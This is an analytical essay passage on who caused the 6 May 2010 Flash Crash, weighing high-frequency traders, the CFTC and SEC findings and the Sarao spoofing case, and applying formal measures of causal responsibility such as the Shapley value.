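Suspicion of high-frequency traders predated the final report. At the U.S. Senate hearing on 20 May, Senator Mark Warner suggested that their rapid growth might have contributed to the crash. Senator Jim Bunning complained that some of them had claimed to be market makers and then pulled out. There was little published evidence for this. The preliminary report said that certain active traders had partly withdrawn from the E-mini around 2:45, but it did not identify them as high-frequency traders.

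In late June, the research firm Market Strategies International surveyed US financial advisers who serve individual investors. More than 80% named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors to the day's volatility. This was their opinion before the final report came out, and the survey's wording doesn't separate high-frequency trading firms from computers in general.

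Critics accused high-frequency traders both of leaving the market and of trading too aggressively in it. The final report supports the first accusation mainly for shares, where some high-frequency firms reduced or stopped their trading while others continued. In the E-mini, where the crash began, individual firms may have left, but the group kept trading. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the volume.

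For a few weeks after the report came out, defenders of high-frequency traders were winning the argument. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, wrote that someone owed the traders an apology and that the cause "wasn't a systemic issue" but an ill-timed trade. Daly's own summary of events hardly supports this, because it also describes share traders pulling back and dealers sending small investors' orders to the exchanges. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), an industry body for firms that trade on their own account, welcomed the report and praised its thoroughness.

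Dave Cummings, who owned the high-frequency firm Tradebot, went further and circulated a letter titled "Waddell Stupidity Caused The Crash". Themis Trading's *The Internalizers and The Flash Crash; Let's Talk Real Villains* (2010) cited the letter and turned attention to internalizers, the dealers who usually fill small investors' orders themselves. Cummings plainly had a motive to blame somebody else, which is a good reason to check his claim against the trading records but does not make it false.

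By December the focus had widened again. Levin still traced the crash to the fund company's order, but spent much of his statement on high-speed trading. He showed the senators a stack of paper nearly five inches high, which listed more than 29,000 orders, changes, trades and cancellations for one large US company's shares in one second. The stack was good evidence that regulators could not keep up, but it did not show who had done what on 6 May.

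Later accusations often rested on how high-frequency trading works in general. In Tulane University's *The high cost of high-frequency trading* (2012), the finance professor David Lesmond described a contagion in which fast traders sell and other algorithms then sell too. The university's writer presented this as Lesmond's strong suspicion and called the crash's origin a mystery. By late 2013, Demos, a US policy organisation, was calling the crash "the unintended result" of high-frequency trading, without that reservation.

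### How the CFTC's economists assigned responsibility

Kirilenko and colleagues, who began their study while working for the CFTC, gave a more careful answer, and their wording changed over time. In December 2010 they concluded that high-frequency traders "did not trigger" the crash but made the volatility worse. In May 2014 they wrote that these traders "did not cause" it but "contributed to it" by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the version published in 2017, they made the narrower claim that the traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell.

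The 2010 version contains a strong reply to the charge that high-frequency traders deserted the market. They normally held so few contracts, compared with the excess selling that day, that they could not have absorbed it without trading in a completely different way. This does not rebut the charge that they pushed prices down by reselling, which the economists accept.

"Did not cause" is therefore too strong for the evidence. If the traders' reselling deepened the fall, a crash of that size might not have happened without it, and their conduct would be one of its causes under the but-for test. The word "trigger", used in 2010, fits the evidence better because the selling program came first and the traders responded to it.

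The 2010 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper sorted accounts largely by how they traded on 6 May, so a firm that built up a large position that day would not have counted as a high-frequency trader. This helped ensure that the group's holdings would look small. The 2017 version removed the problem by sorting intermediaries according to their trading on the three previous days, and the intermediaries' holdings were still small.

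The economists' agreement with the joint report should not count as independent confirmation. According to the 2014 version of their paper, the report's account of the triggering event drew partly on their preliminary analysis.

The economists also wanted to measure how much fast traders' behaviour costs slower market makers, a cost that could make a market more fragile. They could not, because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. They cite an April 2013 Reuters article headlined "CME Group Sparked Shutdown of CFTC's Academic Research Program". CME may have objected to protect its customers' trading secrets or because it disliked the findings, and we can't tell which from the headline. But the headline does show that a company involved in the dispute could influence what researchers were able to study.

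### Why the accounts found different culprits

Differences in trading records probably help explain why the official account singles out one seller in futures but describes types of firms in the share market. CFTC staff had the exchange's account-level data, so they could find a seller that never bought. The SEC had no equivalent for shares. Levin told the December hearing that electronic records of share trades failed to identify the broker and customer behind a trade. In August, Schapiro had said that staff were combining trade and order data with extensive interviews, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC, CFTC to Issue September Report on 'Flash Crash'* (2010).

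The regulators' separate jurisdictions are a weaker explanation, because neither agency's published findings look like an attempt to blame the other. An agency protecting its reputation would prefer to trace a crash to a market it doesn't oversee. The CFTC's staff and economists traced this one to the futures market, which the CFTC oversees, and the SEC's staff co-wrote a report that criticised stub quotes and opaque trade cancellations in the share market, which the SEC oversees.

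People's ideas of normal conduct had more influence on whom they blamed. Waddell & Reed and CME Group regarded a large hedge as ordinary business, so they saw no reason to blame it. Daly took the same view of high-frequency traders clearing their books and found the fund's crude algorithm more remarkable. The economists considered it important that the traders had behaved much the same way on earlier days. But routine conduct can still help cause an accident, as when a lorry that crosses a bridge every morning adds to the load on the morning the bridge collapses.

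*High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (Borch, 2016) studies how people made the crash a significant event by using it as an illustration, most often of how trading algorithms can run amok. Borch suggests that the crash attracts so much attention because it evokes familiar fears of technology and of herds. Herding among machines is hard to reconcile with a justification often given for automation, described in Limn's *Cool Trading*, an essay on automated markets, that it replaces panicky humans with cool machines.

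The documents partly support this. Daly compared the selling program to the enchanted brooms of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, and Levin quoted a trader who called the market a game "played by the machines". Lesmond's account of contagion describes a herd. But the first rumour was that a person had mistyped an order, and Waddell & Reed's defence appealed to neither fear. Borch's explanation works best for why the public continued to see the crash as a warning about high-frequency trading. It does not establish whether the warning was right, since a familiar story can also be true, and the trading records do show these firms reselling into a falling market.

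Those records covered only completed trades, however, so they left out orders that traders placed and then cancelled. In December 2010 Levin had warned that some traders submit and cancel thousands of phony orders to move prices. The charges that US authorities brought against Navinder Sarao in 2015 centred on such orders.

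## The case that a spoofer caused the crash

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao in west London. He traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In a press release that day, the CFTC (2015) accused him of manipulating E-mini prices for more than five years and of contributing to "market conditions that led to the Flash Crash".

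The claim that Sarao was spoofing and the claim that he contributed to the crash need different evidence. Spoofing depends on whether he meant to cancel his orders, which his emails and order records can show. He contributed to the crash only if those orders affected other traders' behavior enough to matter when prices plunged. That depends on how thousands of other traders and programs would have behaved without him.

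### How the orders worked

Sarao's main technique was layering. Suppose the lowest offer to sell is 1,120.00, and he wants to buy for less. His program offers to sell 600 contracts at each of 1,120.75, 1,121.00, 1,121.25 and 1,121.50. Nobody will pay those prices while cheaper contracts are available, but everyone can see 2,400 more contracts for sale. If the lowest offer drops by a tick, the program lowers all four orders by a tick, usually within half a second. If this scares other traders into selling, he buys from them and then cancels the four orders.

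The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) covers twelve days of Navinder Sarao's trading in detail. On those days, his layered orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. He cancelled more than 99% of his layered orders without a trade.

Honest traders also cancel many orders, so the case for spoofing depends on intent, and the evidence of intent is strong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes a January 2009 email in which Sarao asked a programmer to make his software "workable in terms of me moving the market". A month later he complained that other traders were "hitting" his spoof orders, which was costing him money.

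On 6 May the layering program first ran for six minutes from 10:20 a.m. Eastern time. Its longest run began at 12:17 p.m. with five orders of 600 contracts each, and Sarao added a sixth at about 2:13. The FBI agent LaBerta (2015), in *Criminal Complaint*, calculated that these orders made up 20 to 29% of the contracts offered at the ten visible selling prices. The program moved or replaced them more than 19,000 times. When Sarao cancelled them at 2:40:12, they totalled 3,600 contracts worth about $200 million, nearly as many as all the visible buy orders.

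Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 sell orders of either 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before they could trade. The 135 orders totalled 32,046 contracts, but he typically cancelled such orders within two seconds. If each one lasted that long, they were on display for less than five minutes of the 72.

### From visible orders to other traders' selling

According to the CFTC, these orders could move prices because many traders and automated programs compare the number of contracts people want to sell with the number people want to buy. When sell orders far outnumber buy orders, they expect the price to drop, so they sell or stop buying.

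A program might sell whenever visible sell orders exceed three times the buy orders. If other traders are offering 10,000 contracts and bidding for 3,600, the ratio is 2.8 and the program does nothing. Sarao's sell orders for another 3,600 contracts raise the ratio to 3.8, and the program sells. Its sales use up buy orders, which raises the ratio further and may trigger another program with a higher threshold.

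Some real programs probably behaved like this, as the fast traders in the University of Virginia's data-based simulations do. But that does not show how many programs reacted to orders several ticks from the best price, or how strongly.

The government offered two kinds of evidence on that point. The first compares periods when the layering program was on and off. LaBerta reported that in a sample of days from April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 contracts on average when the program was on and by about 500 when it was off. Sarao's own orders are part of that count, so the difference mostly shows that they were large.

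In the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the CFTC's case against Sarao, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that his program typically ran for about seven minutes and that the price dropped by more than one tick on average while it ran. But Sarao chose when to switch it on. If he tended to do so when prices were already falling, part of the drop would have happened without the program.

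Individual examples are even less reliable evidence of Sarao's effect on the price. On 10 March 2014 he kept a layer of 1,500 contracts in the market for nearly an hour and a half, and the indictment's figures show that the price was higher at the end than at the beginning. This was still spoofing, because the offence is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

The second kind of evidence came from a declaration that Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for the CFTC. He measured imbalances in the order book across all ten visible prices and calculated the average price change in the five seconds that followed. He also fitted a statistical model of how orders, trades and prices affect one another. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes his conclusion that the layering contributed to imbalances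 and "market conditions that the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration" before the crash.

Hendershott connected Sarao to the imbalance but left it to the regulators to connect the imbalance to the crash. In *A Matter of Magnitudes*, a blogger who signs as The Professor (2015) immediately objected to Hendershott's price estimates. The blogger argued that the effects Hendershott had measured were so small that they undermined the accusation they were meant to support.

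### A test with the full order book

Aldrich and colleagues checked the claim with data on every change to the visible E-mini order book. They used 34 days, two a month from April 2010 to August 2011, including 6 May, and divided each day into five-second intervals. They then estimated this equation:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ d(t−1) + error

Here *r* is the price change over five seconds, in basis points (hundredths of 1%). The imbalance five seconds earlier, *d*, is the number of contracts for sale minus the number that buyers want, in units of 2,400 contracts, the size of a typical layer. If β₁ is negative, extra sell orders tend to come before a fall in price.

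They repeated the estimate for different parts of the order book, with and without the day of the crash. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Prices counted, from the best outwards | β₁ with 6 May | β₁ without 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0647* | +0.0698* |
| Second and third | +0.0072 | +0.0087 |
| Fourth to seventh | −0.0135* | −0.0084 |
| Eighth to tenth | −0.0099 | −0.0062 |
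| All ten | −0.0026 | +0.0003 |

Sarao usually placed his layers at the fourth to seventh prices, so that row is the closest test of the accusation. An extra 2,400 contracts there came before an average fall of 0.0135 basis points. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the plunge, roughly 37,000 times as much. The effect is statistically significant only when the sample includes 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues point out that this could easily happen if Sarao was spoofing heavily, without moving the market, on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons.

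Dividing 500 by 0.0135 may understate the effect, because it compares five seconds of layering with several minutes of falling prices. If the effect recurred every five seconds and never reversed, Sarao's orders would have lowered the price by about 30 basis points over his longest run, which lasted two hours and 23 minutes. The E-mini fell 361 basis points in the same period.

The same arithmetic gives about half a tick for a typical seven-minute run with 2,000 contracts, not far from the court's figure of more than one tick. The two sides therefore disagree less about the effect of ordinary layering than the ratio of 37,000 suggests. Both figures are tiny compared with the plunge of more than 200 ticks.

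Adding up the effects in this way may overstate the government's case. In a second model, Aldrich and colleagues let prices, trades and orders influence one another, and tracked the effect of a sudden layer of orders for about two minutes. The total effect never exceeded two hundredths of a basis point. In this model, the effect of orders at the fourth to seventh prices was weaker when 6 May was excluded but still statistically significant, so deep orders may have had a real but very small influence.

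### What the test could miss

These estimates are averages over days that were nearly all orderly. In the example of the program with a three-to-one threshold, an extra 3,600 sell orders make no difference when buyers are plentiful, but a large difference when the ratio is already 2.8. If imbalances matter only in a fragile market, an average over 34 days will hide their effect. Such an effect would explain why the estimate is larger when 6 May is included, but so would a coincidence between Sarao's orders and the fall, and one day's data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

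The equation also does not measure liquidity, the subject of Hendershott's conclusion and part of the government's argument. Buyers might have responded to two hours of heavy sell orders by cancelling their bids, which would have left the price almost unchanged until a large seller arrived. A test of this would need to relate Sarao's layers to the later number of buy orders and account for the other reasons buyers had to leave the market that afternoon.

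The test also provides little evidence about the 188- and 289-contract orders. Sarao usually placed them only one or two ticks from the best price and withdrew them within two seconds. Because the measurements were five seconds apart, they would have missed many of these orders.

The most important missing evidence is the code of the programs trading that day. Some of them may have monitored the order book for signals deep in it, and those signals may have helped drive other traders out. Aldrich and colleagues concede that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post". Their simulation produced a crash without a spoofer, but that does not rule the mechanism out.

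### The timing, and the days without a crash

The CFTC says the sharp decline began at 2:41, just under a minute after Sarao cancelled his layered orders. According to the authorities, prices typically recovered when he switched the program off, but this time they collapsed.

That counts against the idea that his layer was pushing the market down, but it doesn't clear him entirely. Buyers who left while the layer was in place might not have returned within a minute of its disappearance. The layer was also in place during the first eight minutes of the fund company's selling program. He kept placing the smaller orders until 2:45, although the authorities did not say how many of the 135 came after 2:40.

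Figures in the complaints also suggest that the order book would have been badly lopsided without Sarao's orders. If his 3,600 contracts were between 20 and 29% of the visible sell orders at 2:40, other traders were offering between about 8,800 and 14,400. Visible buy orders came to roughly 3,600. Without his orders, sell orders would still have outnumbered buy orders by about two and a half to four to one, unless many of the other sellers were reacting to him.

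His trading on other days also weakens the case that he caused the crash. On 5 May, the day before the crash, he ran the layering program for about four hours and 14 minutes, only 11 minutes less than on 6 May. The CFTC counted at least 442 trading days on which he used it, and the market crashed on only one of them. Aldrich and colleagues found several days in late April and early May 2010 when the order book was similarly lopsided.

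Like the fund company's earlier hedges, these other days show that Sarao's conduct alone was not enough to crash the market, but they do not show whether it was necessary for the crash on 6 May. That day also differed from the others, because Sarao's run of more than two hours was unusually long for him and the imbalance in the last half-hour before the plunge was far outside its normal range.

Sarao most likely made an already lopsided order book look somewhat worse and had a small effect on prices before 2:40. Nobody has shown that the plunge would have been avoided or much shallower if he had not traded that day. But his conduct makes it harder to call the 6 May crash a pure system accident in Perrow's sense, because at least one participant was doing something seriously wrong that afternoon.

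### Whether Sarao could have foreseen the crash

Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He had used the same methods many times, and the price moves that followed had never been nearly as large. According to the authorities, he wanted small, temporary price changes that he could trade on, and he made $879,018 on 6 May. They did not claim that he intended to cause a crash.

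Sarao liked turbulent markets. LaBerta quotes a 2012 email in which Sarao wrote that he had made most of his net worth in "no more than 20 days trading", when prices were especially volatile. But liking volatility doesn't mean he expected a trillion-dollar collapse, and a trader who depends on cancelling orders before they fill has reasons to fear a market that moves too fast.

The case against Sarao is stronger if he need only have foreseen some disorder, rather than disorder on this scale. He was deliberately distorting information that other traders relied on, on a day when the market was visibly nervous. Exchanges had also questioned his orders. In March 2010 his broker passed on a complaint from the Chicago exchange about mass cancellations, and told him that such conduct was "not allowed". Sarao apologised, and said he had only been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did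 all day.

The Chicago exchange sent him a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, reminding him to enter orders in good faith. It concerned pre-market orders he had placed in 2008 and 2009. Later that month he told his broker that he had called the exchange and told its staff "to kiss my ass".

Sarao was therefore culpable for deceiving the market, and perhaps for recklessness about the consequences, but that does not make him culpable for the crash. US sentencing guidelines for fraud count the financial harm that a defendant could reasonably have foreseen, so his recommended sentence could have been much longer if a court had attributed even a small fraction of the day's losses to him.

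### What the plea and the sentence settled

Sarao never stood trial. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts against him, one of wire fraud for a scheme that ran from January 2009 to April 2014, and one of spoofing for his orders of 10 March 2014. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other counts after sentencing, including the two that specifically concerned 6 May, for commodities fraud and price manipulation. They could hardly have charged him with spoofing as a separate offence for that day, because the CFTC applied the specific ban on it only from July 2011.

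In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao accepted all the facts alleged in the wire fraud count, including a passage headed with the claim that his activity "contributed to the Flash Crash". Fortune therefore had grounds for reporting that he had pleaded guilty to contributing to the crash.

The text under that heading is more cautious. Prosecutors wrote that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance, which the CFTC and SEC had concluded was one of the causes of the crash. By accepting this, Sarao admitted his part in the imbalance, but the claim that it helped cause the crash still rested on the regulators' report. The plea agreement also has its own statement of facts, which covers his conduct on 6 May, including 14 activations of the layering program and about 85 layered orders, but does not mention the crash.

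The agreement also left open how much of the damage on 6 May, if any, he caused. The two sides based the recommended sentence of 78 to 97 months in prison on his gains of about $12.9 million instead of on other people's losses. They noted that calculating the victims' losses would raise complex questions of fact, and that there might be too many victims to repay.

The civil case ended in the same month, also by agreement. Sarao admitted everything in the CFTC's complaint, and the court found that he had caused artificial prices on 6 May and "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The order cites the CFTC and SEC staffs' preliminary findings from 2010 to link the imbalance to a loss of liquidity and then to the crash. The CFTC (2016) described the result in the same terms. The court did not find that the crash would have been avoided without him.

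A settlement is also weaker evidence than a verdict. Hendershott never had to defend his estimates under cross-examination, and no expert for Sarao presented a rival analysis in court. Sarao agreed to repay his gains, pay a penalty of twice that amount, and accept a permanent trading ban. He also promised not to deny the allegations in public, so his silence about them since then is not evidence either way.

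On 28 January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Navinder Sarao to time served and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). He had spent four months in a London jail in 2015. The original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

Prosecutors themselves had asked that he serve no more time in jail. Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader* lists their reasons, which included his "extraordinary cooperation" in other cases, his autism diagnosis and the loss of most of his profits to fraudsters. Because these reasons are unrelated to what caused the crash, this leniency does not imply a judgment that he had little to do with it.

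Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports Kendall's view that Sarao may have treated markets like a computer game, but that this "does not impact the seriousness of what happened" on 6 May. She insisted on some punishment beyond the four months, for endangering the global economy. But a judge can punish someone for creating a danger without deciding how much of the eventual harm it caused. After the hearing, Bloomberg still reported considerable debate about how much Sarao had contributed.

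## Why causal responsibility is hard to divide among participants

Measuring how much Sarao contributed to the crash requires a rule for dividing responsibility as well as evidence. Even someone who knew exactly what would have happened without each participant, and without every combination of them, would need such a rule, and reasonable rules give different answers. The debate about his contribution assumes that better evidence could reveal its size. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) called the question pointless because an answer would require replaying 6 May without his orders, but even a perfect replay would not settle it.

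### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a market crashes whenever the downward pressure on prices reaches 10 units. Background weakness, such as a thin order book, supplies 4 units, a fund's selling program 5, fast traders 3 and a spoofer 1. The total is 13, so the market crashes. These numbers are not estimates for 6 May.

The but-for test removes one contributor at a time. Without the weakness the pressure is 9, and without the fund it is 8, so removing either prevents the crash. Without the fast traders the pressure is exactly 10, and without the spoofer it is 12, so the market crashes anyway. By this test, the weakness and the fund caused the crash, and the fast traders and the spoofer did not.

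Yet if the fast traders and the spoofer had both stayed away, the pressure would have been 9 and there would have been no crash. Each escapes the test only because the other was there. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) calls this the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is responsible.

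The same problem arises whenever several causes are together more than enough to produce an effect. In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the whole forest. The forest would therefore still burn if one arsonist were absent, so under the but-for test neither of them caused the fire.

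### Causes that depend on a contingency

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that an effect depends on its cause, but they test for it under altered circumstances, which they call a contingency. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome disappears when the event does. The contingency must not do the work itself. If the event stays, the outcome must still occur when any part of the contingency is in place, even if some steps between event and outcome are held at what they actually were.
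3. No smaller part of the event would pass the same test.

If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first one's match, so the first arsonist is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second is too.

The restriction on contingencies deals with a different case, in which two fires approach a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people would say that only fire A destroyed the house. Yet if fire A had never started, whether the house burned would have depended on fire B. The restriction excludes fire B as a cause by holding fixed the fact that it never burned the house. With that fact fixed, the house survives if fire A is removed, even though fire B is still on its way.

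In the invented crash, all four contributors are causes. Removing the spoofer leaves a pressure of 12, and removing the fast traders as well lowers it to 9. Removing only the fast traders leaves 10, and removing the spoofer as well lowers it to 9. The definition improves on one that counts neither the spoofer nor the fast traders as a cause, but it only separates causes from non-causes, so the spoofer's 1 unit counts as a cause just as the fund's 5 units do.

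### Degrees and shares of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a scale. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

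In the invented crash, the weakness and the fund each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the crash depends on each of them without any change to the scenario. The fast traders and the spoofer each have a degree of 1/2, because the crash depends on each of them only after one change, the removal of the other.

These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their measure also treats the fast traders and the spoofer alike, though the fast traders supply three times as much pressure. They suggest a variant in which each contributor has a weight, and its degree is that weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change. With pressure as the weight, the fast traders' degree becomes 3/4 and the spoofer's 1/4, while the weakness and the fund stay at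 1.

The degrees also depend on how one counts the participants, even if everyone in the market behaves the same way. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in their high-frequency group. If 16 equal firms supply the fast traders' 3 units, the spoofer and ten other firms must be removed before any one firm is decisive. That is 11 changes, so each firm's degree is 1/12. The spoofer's degree also drops from 1/2 to 1/12, because 11 firms must be removed before its 1 unit of pressure is decisive.

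The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does divide a total into portions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For the crash, imagine the four contributors arriving one at a time in a random order. Whichever one brings the pressure to 10 gets the credit for that order, and a contributor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit. In symbols:

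share of *i* = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without *i*)]

The sum covers every group S that includes contributor *i*. |S| is the size of the group, n is the total number of contributors, and v(S) is 1 if the group is enough for a crash and 0 otherwise.

The fast traders are decisive in only one group, which also contains the weakness and the fund. Because this group contains three of the four factors, their share is 2! × 1! / 4!, or 1/12. The spoofer is decisive only in the group it forms with the weakness and the fund, so it also gets 1/12. The weakness and the fund are each decisive in both of those groups and in the group of all four, so each gets 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or 5/12.

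| Contributor | Pressure | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background weakness | 4 | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| Fund | 5 | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| Fast traders | 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Spoofer | 1 | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives three conditions that only the Shapley formula satisfies. The shares must add up to the total, they must not depend on how the players are labelled, and a player's share in two games combined must equal the sum of its shares in each. These conditions are good reasons to prefer the formula to an improvised rule. However, they make the division consistent without showing that it is just, and the shares are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them.

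### How the shares change with disputed facts

Suppose an investigator discovers that the spoofer had no effect. The pressure is then 12, and removing the fast traders leaves 9. The fast traders are now a but-for cause, along with the weakness and the fund, and each of the three has a share of 1/3. The fast traders' share has quadrupled, although they traded just as before. Any spoofer effect smaller than 1 unit gives the same result, because the weakness, the fund and the spoofer together then fall short of 10.

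By this measure, the high-frequency firms' share of responsibility for the 6 May crash depends on the effect of Sarao's orders, which is disputed. That effect was probably very small, but nobody can determine its exact size. The firms could reduce their own share by showing that it was large.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. Halpern and Pearl note that a forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen cannot be a cause in a model that leaves it in the background. Someone might likewise treat the market's weakness that day as background. The other contributors then have to supply 6 units in total, so the fund's Shapley share rises from 5/12 to 2/3, and the fast traders and the spoofer get 1/6 each. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model a strength, because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world. But people already disagree about that for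 the Flash Crash, since those who blame one bad trade treat the fragile market as background, while those who blame the system count it as a cause.

A but-for test also requires specifying what would have happened instead. The fund company might not have sold at all, or might have spread the sale over several hours, as Waddell & Reed had done with an earlier order. If a slower sale would still have supplied 2 units, the total would be 10 and the market would crash anyway. The decision to sell would then be a but-for cause, but the decision to sell quickly would not. If the slower sale would have supplied only 1 unit, both decisions would be but-for causes.

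In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) build such alternatives into their measure. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Their version of the Shapley value gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24. The first car gets more because it was better able to prevent the collision. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because it is the chance that they would have collided even if both had braked. A similar calculation for 6 May would require the chance that the market would still have crashed if every participant had acted as carefully as possible, which nobody knows.

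### Feedback

Adding up units of pressure also assumes that each participant's contribution is independent of the others'. The CFTC and SEC staffs described a feedback loop in which the selling program and the high-frequency traders amplified each other.

Suppose the fund alone would supply 3 units and the fast traders alone 1, but together they supply 8. Their interaction adds 4 units that belong to neither. Splitting these equally gives the fund 5 units and the fast traders 3, as before, and the total is still 13. But removing the fast traders now takes away their own unit and the 4 extra ones, which leaves 8 and prevents the crash. The fast traders, the weakness and the fund are therefore each a but-for cause with a share of 1/3. The spoofer's unit never makes a difference, so its share is zero.

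The total pressure and each participant's apparent contribution are the same in both versions. Trading records from a single afternoon might not show which version is true, and so might not settle whether the fast traders' share is 1/12 or 1/3. This problem applies to the real crash because we don't know for certain whether the selling program sped up while prices were falling.

Halpern and Pearl's main definition assumes that there is no feedback. To handle feedback, they suggest giving every event a time, so that the fund's sales at 2:41 affect the traders' reselling, which affects the fund's sales at 2:42. This removes the circularity but turns one selling program into a long series of sales. Each sale has its own degree of responsibility, and because these degrees are not shares of a total, a modeller cannot simply add them to get the fund's overall degree of responsibility.

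Feedback can also make tiny causes decisive. In line with the sandpile comparison, Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions that day could have set off the fall. If so, an ordinary sale by a small investor might pass the but-for test as a cause of the crash, and passing the test would be very weak evidence of responsibility for it.

### Causation and fault

None of these measures determines who was at fault. Chockler and Halpern address one element of fault, what a person could have foreseen, with a separate measure called the degree of blame. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible beforehand. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree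 of blame of 1/10.

If the fund's managers thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the market was weak enough for their sale to be decisive, their degree of blame would be 0.001. But courts often ask what people should have known. If a careful seller would have checked the order book, seen how thin it was, and put the chance at one in 50, the degree of blame would be 0.02. The choice between these figures depends on how much care a large seller owes to everyone else in the market, which the measure does not determine.

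Thompson sets a fairly demanding standard for people in charge of complex organisations. To be responsible for a disaster, they need only have foreseen that the kind of mistake behind it was likely, not the particular mistake. On this standard, the fund company would not be excused by the fact that nobody could have predicted a trillion-dollar collapse. The question would be whether a competent manager should have expected a large order with no price limit to cause serious disorder in a nervous market. Similar hedges had passed without a crash, which counts in the company's favour.

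Whether a trader broke a rule is separate from the trader's share of causal responsibility, since a spoofer with a share of zero has still deceived other traders. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which matter morally. Mu and Najib likewise do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

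Shares of responsibility also don't determine what anyone should pay. Chockler and Halpern note that under joint and several liability, a principle of American law, a victim can recover the full loss from one wrongdoer if another has no money. If two people break a $100 bottle together and one can't pay, the other may owe the whole $100, even if each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Thompson, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, also distinguishes one cause among many from the one people cite as "the cause". An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but people can reasonably cite the executive if he or she neglected a duty. This helps explain why Sarao, whose conduct was plainly wrong, so readily became the main suspect.

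### The problem of many hands

Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used "the problem of many hands" to name the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision to which many contributed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in a 1996 essay, which Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisit in a 2022 paper. The essay identifies four barriers to accountability: many hands, developers who treat bugs as unavoidable, people who blame the computer, and software owners who escape liability for their software.

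Blaming the computer was common after 6 May. CNNMoney, for example, reported in a headline that a "trading program" had sparked the crash, but people had chosen the program and its settings. The crash involved few bugs, but someone who reads Perrow as saying that accidents are inevitable can dismiss a market crash much as a developer dismisses a software error.

The problem of many hands is even greater in a market than in a government department. A department has a head who can at least accept formal responsibility, but nobody was in charge of the fund company, its broker, the high-frequency firms and the exchanges together. This makes individual responsibility harder to assign, but not necessarily impossible. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible when people act together.

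Calling the crash a system accident may excuse people who deserve some blame. Perrow's theory began partly as a defence of people who had been blamed unfairly. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote of Three Mile Island (quoted in Understanding Society). But the people who design, run and regulate systems usually have more power over them than an operator in a control room. Perrow himself rejected a system explanation of the 2008 financial crisis. He argued in *The meltdown was not an accident* that complexity and tight coupling had only made deception easier and its consequences more extensive, and he pointed to a decade of deregulation and plentiful warnings.

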